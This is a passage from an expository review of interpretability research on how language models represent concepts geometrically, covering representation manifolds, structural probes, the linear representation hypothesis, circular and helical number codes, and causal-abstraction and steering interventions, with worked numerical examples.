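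Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, represent each country by a set of points instead of one. Each point is a BERT vector for one of 50 phrases that ChatGPT generated about the country. The distance from one country to another is the largest distance from any point in the first set to its nearest point in the second. This distance can change when the countries are swapped. If one set lies inside another, the distance from the inner set to the outer is 0, but the distance from the outer to the inner usually isn't. The model's predictions correlated with similarity judgements from about 200 people.

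The distance between two activation vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't match a judgement that changes with the order of comparison. But Tversky thought that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. His evidence also concerns people's judgements, and the number of days between two dates is the same in both directions however people judge it. The objection therefore has little force when a researcher compares activations with dates or temperatures.

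### From a continuous match to a match in distance

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) applies a similar idea to the inside of language models. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. A feature that can only be present or absent has a single value. The years of the twentieth century form an interval, where the distance between two years is the difference between them. Dates in the year form a circle, since 31 December is one day from 1 January.

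Their theory assumes that an activation vector is a sum with one term for each feature present in the text:

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ(x) v(x).

For each feature, the number ρ specifies how strongly the feature is present, and the unit vector v represents its value. If the feature is "year", for example, v is one vector for 1914 and another for 1969.

The first hypothesis is that some continuous one-to-one mapping φ takes each value to its vector. Modell and colleagues also assume that the set of values is compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its end points. The inverse of φ is then continuous too, so φ is a homeomorphism. Without compactness, the inverse may not be continuous. For example, wrapping the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1 once around a circle is continuous and one-to-one, but it puts 0.999 right beside 0, so the inverse takes neighbouring points on the circle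 to numbers that are far apart. With compactness, an interval of years must become a curve that never crosses itself, and a circle of dates must become a loop. This curve or loop is the representation manifold.

The curve can bend through many dimensions, and Modell and colleagues suggest why this might be useful. The next layer of a network starts by computing weighted sums of the activations. If a layer stores only a temperature z, a weighted sum with a threshold can separate cold from hot, but it can't pick out the temperatures between 15 and 50 °C. If the layer stores both z and z², the temperatures lie on a parabola instead of a straight line, and the sum 65z − z² − 750 is positive between 15 and 50 and negative outside that range.

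A homeomorphism can stretch the curve unevenly, so it says nothing about distance. The second hypothesis adds that, for values no further apart than some small ε, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

cosine of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g is a smooth function with a negative slope at 0. The theorem is that the length of any path along the manifold then equals the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values, multiplied by the constant √(−2g′(0)). The proof has three steps:

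1. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × their cosine.
2. The cosine of a vector with itself is 1, so for a short step d the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d². The distance between the vectors is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) × d.
3. We divide a path into n short steps and add them up. The error in each step is at most proportional to d², so doubling the number of steps halves the bound on the total error. As n grows, the error disappears.

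For example, if the half circle of temperatures from 0 to 100 °C has a radius of 1, the constant is π/100. Along the curve, the distance from 0 to 100 is 3.14, twice the distance of 1.57 from 0 to 50. In a straight line, 0 was only 1.4 times as far from 100 as from 50. The theorem thus allows the curve to bend as long as distances along it are right, and it doesn't require cosines between distant values to match anything.

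The conclusion depends mostly on the second hypothesis, which already requires equal short steps to produce equal changes in cosine everywhere on the curve. Whether a model satisfies it is an empirical question.

### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues examined vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector into a sum of a few vectors from a learned list, to isolate the part that concerns years. They then linked each year's vector to its 10 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route along these links from 1900 to each year. The order of the years by route length matched their chronological order almost perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation of over 0.99.

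The distances did not match the number of years, because the model spreads recent years further apart. Modell and colleagues therefore tried a different scale, the logarithm of 2019 minus the year. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Distances along the curve had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale. Both scales put the years in the same order, so testing only the order could not have shown which scale fits better.

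Newman's objection applies to this result in a mild form. Any curve of finite length matches the years perfectly under *some* distance, since we can define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. The logarithmic scale is much less arbitrary, because one simple formula fits a hundred years and 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. But the researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, and they tested it on the same vectors. Predicting another model's scale from that model's release date would be a stronger test.

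For dates and colours, they used OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, which turns a whole text into a vector with 3,072 entries. Both sets of vectors formed rough loops. The colours followed the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. For dates, distance along the loop had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the number of days around the year, although cosines between distant dates didn't fit. The researchers call the match for colours only weakly plausible, even though they had removed pale colours and some outliers.

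These matches appear only after reducing the vectors to a few dimensions. Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded dimensions are just noise, because those dimensions often have a clear structure too. They think the model probably represents similarity between dates in a richer way than a circle can. Their method of measuring distances along the curve is also fragile, because a single link between two distant parts can create a shortcut and greatly reduce the estimates. They suggest testing whether a model uses such a curve by steering the model's activations along it.

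### Syntax trees and squared distance

Researchers had tested for distances in language models before, though with a distance they fitted to the data. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the grammatical structure of sentences. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "Anna gives Ben books", "Anna", "Ben" and "books" all depend on "gives", so each is one link from "gives" and two links from the other two.

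No arrangement of points has these as its straight-line distances. "Anna" and "Ben" would each have to be 1 unit from "gives" and 2 units from each other, which is possible only if they are on opposite sides of it. "Books" would then have to be opposite both of them, which is impossible. Squared distances can match the tree, however. If we put "gives" at (0, 0, 0) and the other words at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distances are 1 and 2. Coenen, Reif and colleagues showed in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) that this works for every tree. They assign each link a unit vector at right angles to all the others, and place each word at the sum of the vectors on the path to it from the root.

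Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix B so that the squared length of B(h₁ − h₂) is as close as possible to the number of links in the parse tree between two words with activation vectors h₁ and h₂. They then connected the words of new sentences into the tree with the smallest total distance. For the best layer of BERT-large, these trees contained 82.5% of the correct links, ignoring direction, compared with 48.9% when each word was linked to the next one. A version of ELMo, an earlier language model, with random weights in the layer that combines words gave 59.8%, so the probe detected something that the models had learned.

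In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether the probe relied on meaning by using grammatical sentences made of nonsense words. The probes they tested did worse on these sentences in every setting, and for one probe, BERT's lead over the baseline shrank by 53%. Distance also leaves out what kind of link connects two words and which word depends on the other. In *A Polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) recovered both by adding the direction between the words' vectors.

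### Finding the pairing from distances alone

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which vector went with which year, colour or word. Gromov–Wasserstein matching tries to find the pairing without this information. It starts with two tables of distances, D for one set of items and D′ for the other, and looks for weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² Γ(i, k) Γ(j, l).

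The weight Γ(i, k) is how strongly the method pairs item i with item k, and every item has the same total weight. The sum is small if items in one table are as far apart as the items they are paired with in the other.

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* (Kawakita et al., 2024) applies this method to similarity ratings of 93 colours. The ratings of people with typical colour vision aligned well with those of GPT-4, and less well with those of GPT-3.5. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita and colleagues correctly matched colours between groups of people with typical colour vision, but not between these groups and people with atypical colour vision.

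There are over 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours, so a largely correct pairing is strong evidence that the distances agree in detail. Such a pairing also suggests that the similarities between colours are irregular enough that rotating the colour circle would not preserve them. But the study compared the language models' ratings, not their activations, so it doesn't show how the models store colours.

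Like RSA, the method can match the four temperatures to their logarithms in reverse order. If we scale both sets so that the longest distance in each is 1, the squared differences in distance add up to 0.66 for the correct pairing but only 0.02 for the reversed one.

### The choice of inner product

The most serious objection to preserving distances is that different distances can produce exactly the same behaviour. In the last step of a language model, the network multiplies the final activation vector h by a matrix U, which has one row for each token, to give each token a score. Let A be any matrix that has an inverse. If we replace h by Ah and U by UA⁻¹, the scores are

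(UA⁻¹)(Ah) = Uh.

The angles and distances have changed, but the output has not. Suppose A multiplies the second entry of every activation vector by 10 and leaves the first unchanged. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.10. A token whose row in U was (2, 3) now has the row (2, 0.3), so its score for the second vector is still 5. Rankings of distance can change too, as they did when we recorded the time of temperature readings in minutes instead of hours, so RSA has the same problem as a test of exact distances.

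This freedom varies across a network. Many layers rescale each vector by its size before using it, or set negative entries to zero, and most choices of A would disturb these operations. Training may also favour some of the equivalent versions. Still, at any purely linear step, we can't tell from the outputs alone which distances are right.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines how training affects the problem in linear models that recommend items to users by multiplying two learned matrices. Training usually includes a penalty on large values. If the penalty applies to the product of the matrices, we can rescale the dimensions freely and get almost any cosines. In one case, an equally good solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique,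 but they depend on the choice of penalty, which had nothing to do with similarity. One remedy the paper suggests is to train a model on cosine similarity directly.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead looked for a better way to measure angles. Lengths and angles both come from an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The ordinary rule multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product, under which two concepts are at right angles if they can vary independently. Gender and language are one such pair, because a word can be masculine or feminine in either English or French, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

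Under their assumptions, one such inner product uses the covariance matrix of the rows of U, a table of how the entries of the token vectors vary together. It uses the matrix itself for activations and its inverse for token vectors, which cancels the effect of A. Suppose the covariance matrix in our example was originally the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After the change, the second entries in U are a tenth as large, so their variance is 0.01. The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 10) is still 1, and their lengths are 1 and √(1 + 0.01 × 100) = √2, so the cosine is again 0.71.

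In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, most pairs of independent concepts were nearly at right angles under this inner product. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well there, but not in Google's Gemma-2B. The proposal still involves an arbitrary choice, because requiring right angles leaves one positive number free for each independent concept. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1. Changing them would keep the right angles but alter other angles and distances. Their inner product also comes from U, so it is most informative about the final layer and less so about a layer like the one where Modell and colleagues found the years.

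The structural probe avoids the objection in another way. If someone replaces every h by Ah, the probe can learn BA⁻¹ instead of B, which gives exactly the same distances. But researchers choose the distance because it fits the tree, so they need new sentences and comparisons with untrained networks to show that the fit is meaningful.

For the years in GPT-2, the objection affects the scale more than the order. Any invertible A keeps the curve unbroken and the years in order, but it can stretch some decades more than others. The logarithmic scale therefore holds only relative to ordinary cosine similarity, and a different inner product might give a different scale. The dates are a better case for preserving distances, because people compare text embeddings by cosine similarity, so changing the cosines would change what the system does.

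## The view that directions and differences must be preserved

An invertible matrix can change the distances and angles between activation vectors without changing a network's output, but like any affine map it keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Someone who thinks distances in activation space are arbitrary can therefore require directions and differences to match instead. For temperature, this would mean that going from 15 to 50 °C moves the activation vector by the same amount and in the same direction as going from 50 to 85 °C.

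An affine map, which sends each vector h to Ah + t, preserves this relation. The difference between two vectors becomes

(Ah₂ + t) − (Ah₁ + t) = A(h₂ − h₁).

The shift t cancels, so two pairs of vectors that had equal differences before the change still have equal differences after it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised this formulation in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 447 papers from 2025 alone that use the term.

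The main argument for the hypothesis is that layers read activations by computing weighted sums, so a later layer can read a feature with a single weighted sum if the feature has its own direction. Directions also depend less than distances on how we write the network down. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports a theorem about language models that give the same probabilities as one another for every text. Under certain conditions, each linear property holds either in all such models or in none.

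However, "linear" can mean several things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, including these:

- **Differences:** the same change in a concept always adds the same vector to the activations.
- **Read-out:** some weighted sum of the activations gives the concept's value.
- **Sums:** each activation vector is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present.

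Requiring that a weighted sum can read a quantity from the activations is weaker than requiring that equal differences in the quantity produce equal differences in the activations. Suppose a layer stores each temperature z as the pair (z, z²). A weighted sum can read the temperature exactly, because the first entry is the temperature. But going from 15 to 50 °C adds (35, 2,275), while going from 50 to 85 °C, also a 35 °C rise, adds (35, 4,725), and these vectors point in different directions.

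Reading a concept and changing it also require different kinds of vector. Suppose adding (1, 1) to an activation makes a text warmer, and a probe with weights (1, 1) measures that warmth. If we multiply the second entry of every activation by 10, the vector to add becomes (1, 10), but the probe's weights must become (1, 0.1) to give the same reading. The cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.20. So even if a change of coordinates preserves both the equal differences and the probe's readings, whether the two vectors point in the same direction depends on the inner product.

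### Word analogies

The best-known evidence for equal differences comes from word vectors. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers turned this into a test with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". The predicted answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to b − a + c.

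Accuracy on analogy tests depends on the questions. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on earlier tests but under 30% on BATS, a larger test published in 2016. A correct answer shows only that no other candidate had a higher cosine, which can happen even when the two differences are unequal. The test also relies on cosines, which aren't needed to define equal differences.

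There is a simple explanation of why the differences should sometimes be equal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe work by Korchinski and colleagues, who derive the analogies from how often words occur near each other. Word-vector methods choose vectors whose products roughly reproduce these frequencies. Suppose only gender and royalty matter, and each pair of words scores 1 for an attribute they share and −1 for one they don't. "King" and "queen" then score 0, and "king" and "woman" score −2. These vectors reproduce all the scores:

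| Word | Gender | Royalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | −1 |
| king | 1 | 1 |
| queen | −1 | 1 |

Going from "man" to "woman" adds (−2, 0), and so does going from "king" to "queen". If attributes interact, or if two words occur together for some unrelated reason, the differences needn't be equal. This may be why so many analogies in BATS fail.

### Place, time and facts

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the activations of larger models, Llama 2 and Pythia, to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off about halfway through the network. As Williams points out, the activity for an event falls between the activity for earlier and later events along the relevant dimension, so the activations match the events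 in order and betweenness.

This is compatible with the finding that GPT-2's vectors for years lie on a curve. A linear probe projects the vectors onto one direction, and a curve that bends through many dimensions can still run steadily along one of them. The points (z, z²), for example, lie on a curve, but their first coordinate is z itself. Success with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the values lie on a straight line.

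Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied facts such as which city is the capital of a country. They tried to predict the vector o for the answer from the vector s for the subject:

o ≈ Ws + b.

If the matrix W leaves every vector unchanged, the formula o = Ws + b always places the answer o at a fixed difference b from the subject s. Other matrices can stretch or rotate the vectors first, so the formula covers many more relations. The researchers estimated W by measuring how small changes in s affect o and averaging over several examples. The formula worked well for countries and capitals but badly for companies and their CEOs, although the models had learned both.

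According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that relations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B tended to be linear if their subjects and answers often occurred together in the training data. That could explain the difference between capitals and CEOs, but it is a correlation, and nobody has shown that frequency is the only factor.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, applied the method to hierarchies, such as Osaka being part of Japan and Japan part of Eastern Asia. They fitted a separate map for each level and tested it on branches they had left out of the fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They included only facts that the models got right.

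They also tried to change the answers. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted a vector for "part of France" from the activation for Paris and added one for "part of Germany". They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table shows how often they could read and change the answer in two of their four models.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: read | Llama 3.1 8B: changed | Qwen3 14B: read | Qwen3 14B: changed |
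| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

The category of an organism was slightly easier to read in Qwen than in Llama, but much harder to change. So being able to read a category with a linear method is a poor guide to whether the same method can change it. Qwen may still use these directions, because the added vector could have had the wrong length or missed part of what the model uses. Sakata and colleagues also found that the hierarchies occupied 150 to 250 dimensions, mostly different ones for each domain. This is a small part of spaces with 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, but far more than a single direction for "is part of".

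### Categories and hierarchies

We can look for a direction from "male" to its opposite, "female", but "animal" has no obvious opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the hypothesis to such concepts. Their theory concerns the final layer's token scores, which the model turns into probabilities proportional to e^score. They measure angles with the causal inner product.

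They start by requiring that adding a vector for "animal" to an activation make animal words more likely without favouring one kind of animal over another. If it raises the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 2 each, both become about 7.4 times as likely relative to words whose scores haven't changed, and the ratio between them stays the same. The animal vector must therefore have the same dot product with both word vectors, so its dot product with their difference is 0. This means that differences between kinds of animal are at right angles to the animal vector.

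The same reasoning applies between levels of a hierarchy. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 3, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 3). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (0, 3, 0), and subtracting it from "bird" gives (0, 0, 3). Both differences are orthogonal to "animal", but the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are not, since each has a cosine of 0.55 with "animal". Orthogonality thus represents the relation between a concept and whatever distinguishes its subtypes.

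A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile becomes a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues derive this by assuming that the model can divide the probability among the alternatives in any way. Suppose each alternative is one word, and the vector for "fish" is halfway between those for "mammal" and "reptile". The score for "fish" would then always be the average of the other two scores. If a text made "mammal" and "reptile" equally likely, "fish" would have to be just as likely. On a simplex, no corner lies between two others, so no word's score has to be the average of two others.

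This also suggests why ordered values might not lie on a straight line. A text can leave open whether some water is icy or boiling while making clear that it isn't lukewarm. A model whose word vectors for temperature lay on a line couldn't give both "icy" and "boiling" higher final scores than "lukewarm".

Park and colleagues tested Gemma and Llama 3 and found that more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, fitted the predictions. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on categories that shouldn't fit. Words for joy were at right angles to sadness, although we would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random, unrelated objects also formed simplices. Random token vectors from before training gave the same results.

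One reason is that the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activation space. The causal inner product also pushes the token vectors towards right angles. Once they are at right angles, any category we make up has the predicted geometry. Suppose three unrelated words have vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the category's vector is their average. The difference between the first word and the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its dot product with the average is 0.

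Comparing a concept with the wrong parent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we replace "animal" with a random vector x and test whether "mammal" minus x is at right angles to x. The dot product of "mammal" and x is close to 0, so the result is roughly minus the squared length of x. As Lee and colleagues note, the test then fails just because x has a length, so the failure isn't evidence about how "mammal" is represented.

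Nava and Wyart make a more specific prediction, based on the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. Suppose bird, fish, flower and tree each have a co-occurrence score of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with their nearest relative and 0.1 with the other two. The variation in the resulting word vectors then has a strength of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3 along the contrast between animals and plants, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 along the contrast between bird and fish. The largest differences between the vectors should therefore separate the main branches of the hierarchy, and smaller differences should separate the categories within each branch.

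They found this order in simple word vectors and in the token vectors of Gemma 2B. The order is better evidence of a hierarchy than right angles, because we have no reason to expect it in categories of unrelated words. But the finding also means a model could acquire this geometry from word frequencies, without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

These results mostly concern the final layer or simple word vectors. In experiments, linear probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers of a network, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

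### Black and white, mine and yours

Whether a representation is linear can depend on how we describe the domain. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to read the state of the board from the activations of a network trained only on sequences of moves. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer.

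Together with whose turn it is, both descriptions give the same information. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is about to move, or if it is yours and White is about to move. Suppose the network stores 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", followed by 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's:

| | Black to move | White to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine | (1, 1): black | (1, −1): white |
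| Yours | (−1, 1): white | (−1, −1): black |

We can identify whose disc it is from the first number alone, but we can't identify its colour by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. The two black cases and the two white cases have the same midpoint, (0, 0), and a weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. If the sum were above the threshold for both black cases and below it for both white ones, it would have to be both above and below the threshold at (0, 0), which is impossible.

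If researchers had only tried black and white, they could have concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. But the hypothesis is much easier to confirm if researchers may keep redescribing the domain until a probe works. "Mine" and "yours" are a reasonable choice because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when stated in these terms. The choice would be even more convincing if it had been made before the first probe failed.

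### Circles and helices

This kind of redescription probably won't help with the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found roughly circular arrangements of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. When Modell and colleagues plotted the Mistral vectors in three dimensions instead of two, the loops also bent up and down.

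The days of the week can't have distinct vectors with the same difference between each day and the next. If going to the next day always added the same vector v, then starting from Monday, we would be at Monday + 7v after a week. This has to be Monday again, so v would be 0 and all the days would have the same vector. When the days are evenly spaced in order around a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in almost opposite directions.

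The days still fit at least one version of the hypothesis. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn takes each day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map. "Is the day after" therefore fits Hernandez and colleagues' formula, even though it has no single direction. W is the rotation, and b is 0 if the circle is centred on the origin.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit sums as a helix. One coordinate grows with the number, while others trace circles. On a circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The circle preserves addition up to multiples of ten, but by adding angles instead of vectors. Only the coordinate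 that grows with the number preserves order, since on the circle 9 is next to 0 and in the same place as 19.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a separate circle for each digit. If each circle has radius 1, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart. 39 and 49 differ by one step on one circle, so they are 0.62 apart, while 39 and 40 differ by one step on both circles, so they are 0.87 apart. This code is convenient for working with digits, but it puts 39 closer to 49 than to 40.

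### What the hypothesis still excludes

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a feature may have more than one dimension. Modell and colleagues' version gives each feature its own subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something larger. The feature for days then needs a plane instead of a line. Yao and colleagues think this is still a linear hypothesis, because an invertible linear map sends lines to lines and planes to planes.

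This reply could make the hypothesis trivial. Any 12 vectors lie in a subspace with at most 12 dimensions, so the months would have their own subspace even if their vectors were random. The informative fact is that the months lie close to a subspace with far fewer than 12 dimensions.

The hypothesis also excludes features that don't combine by addition. If the activations are sums, changing "June" to "July" should add the same vector in a sentence about Paris as in one about Rome. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested addition in an image network. They added its vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its vector for a picture of both. Across 10 such examples, the sums matched the vectors for the combined pictures significantly better than a baseline did. Adding the pictures'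 pixels gave no significant match, so the network had made the objects additive. But 10 examples are few, and objects side by side are an easy case. A month and a city in one sentence may affect each other's meaning more.

Even if the activations are sums, a later layer may not be able to read each feature. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could then come from the third feature alone or from the first two together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore treat linear representation and linear access as separate assumptions. They prove that even under both, the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of units, so the hypothesis hardly limits how many features a network can have.

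Some arrangements are still hard to reconcile with this view. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that GRUs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, represent an item's position in concentric layers. If the layers are complete spheres, no weighted sum of the activations can separate an inner sphere from an outer one, because every point on the inner sphere is halfway between two points on the outer one.

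Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is not well defined as a general claim. Onions and circles refute the version on which every feature has its own direction. No counterexample can refute the version on which some features do, since its defenders can always say they didn't mean that feature. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, the layer, the feature, the set of texts and the largest acceptable error. For example, researchers might claim that, at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a weighted sum of the activations predicts the year mentioned in a news article to within two years on average. This could be false, and a model that passes this test for the year could fail a similar one for the day. Lee and colleagues treat it as a separate claim that the model uses the year it represents. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations and check whether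 the output changes accordingly.

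## The view that the effects of interventions must be preserved

Some researchers require the mapping itself to pass the test for whether a network uses what it represents. Suppose a mapping pairs one activation vector with 15 °C and another with 50 °C. Replacing the first vector with the second must then change the output in the way that a rise from 15 to 50 °C would under their hypothesis about how the network works.

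### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this condition into a framework called causal abstraction, drawing on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give a formal version. An algorithm is a set of variables with rules for computing each variable from earlier ones. A mapping τ translates each state of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then intervening:

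τ(the network's state after an intervention) = τ(the network's state) after the matching intervention.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. We suspect that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the part of its activations that we think stores S. Then we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replace the same part with the recorded one, and let the network finish. In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9 while z stays at 3, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would mean that the part had no effect. An answer of 15 would suggest that the part held the whole total, and an answer of 9 would suggest that it held only x, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

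A single swap is weak evidence, however. We would also get 12 if the part stored y + z (giving 1 + 11) or x + z (giving 2 + 10), because each number in the source is 3 larger than the one in the base. With (4, 6, 10) as the source, we would get 13 if the part stored x + y, 17 if it stored y + z, and 16 if it stored x + z. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs.

Even if every swap gave the right answer, we would learn nothing about order or distance among the states for S, because the network could still use them as entries in a look-up table. The swaps would be good evidence that the network uses the states, but not that it uses the relations between them, which Shea requires.

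### Searching for a variable

We first have to know which part of the activations to swap, and often no set of units works. Suppose a layer with two units stores S and z by adding S times (3, 4) to z times (−4, 3). The base has S = 3 and z = 3, so its activation is (−3, 21). The source has S = 9 and z = 6, so its activation is (3, 54). We want the activation with S from the source and z from the base, which is (15, 45). Swapping the first unit gives (3, 21) and swapping the second gives (−3, 54), so neither works. But if we rotate the axes to lie along (3, 4) and (−4, 3), swapping the first coordinate gives (15, 45).

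Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Apply an invertible function φ, originally a rotation, to the activations for the base and the source.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's, undo φ, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust φ, but not the network, until the outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

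The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of new swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

### Steering along a curve

An interchange intervention jumps from one value to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead moved activations gradually to test whether the shape of a representation manifold matters for what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded activations from a late layer at the last token of each question.

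To fit a curve to the activations, they kept only the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. They then averaged the vectors for all questions with the same answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both went into the average for Wednesday. Finally, they drew a smooth curve through the averages, closing it into a loop for days and months.

They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gave to each possible answer. Here they measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by taking the square root of each probability, computing the straight-line distance between the results and dividing it by √2. If one set is 64% Monday and 36% Tuesday, and the other is the reverse, the square roots are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is 0.2. The probabilities for days formed a loop too, because the model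 gave most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

The first two columns of numbers show how well distances in activation space correlated with distances along the behaviour curve. The last two show how far the model's answers deviated from that curve when the researchers steered the model, so lower is better.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered in a straight line |
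| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used the true order to draw the activation curves. If the letters had random vectors of equal length, neighbouring letters would all be about equally far apart. The distance along a curve through them in alphabetical order would then grow steadily with the number of letters, and would match any behaviour curve with roughly even steps. The results for days and months are better evidence, because the order along those activation curves came from the positions of the averages.

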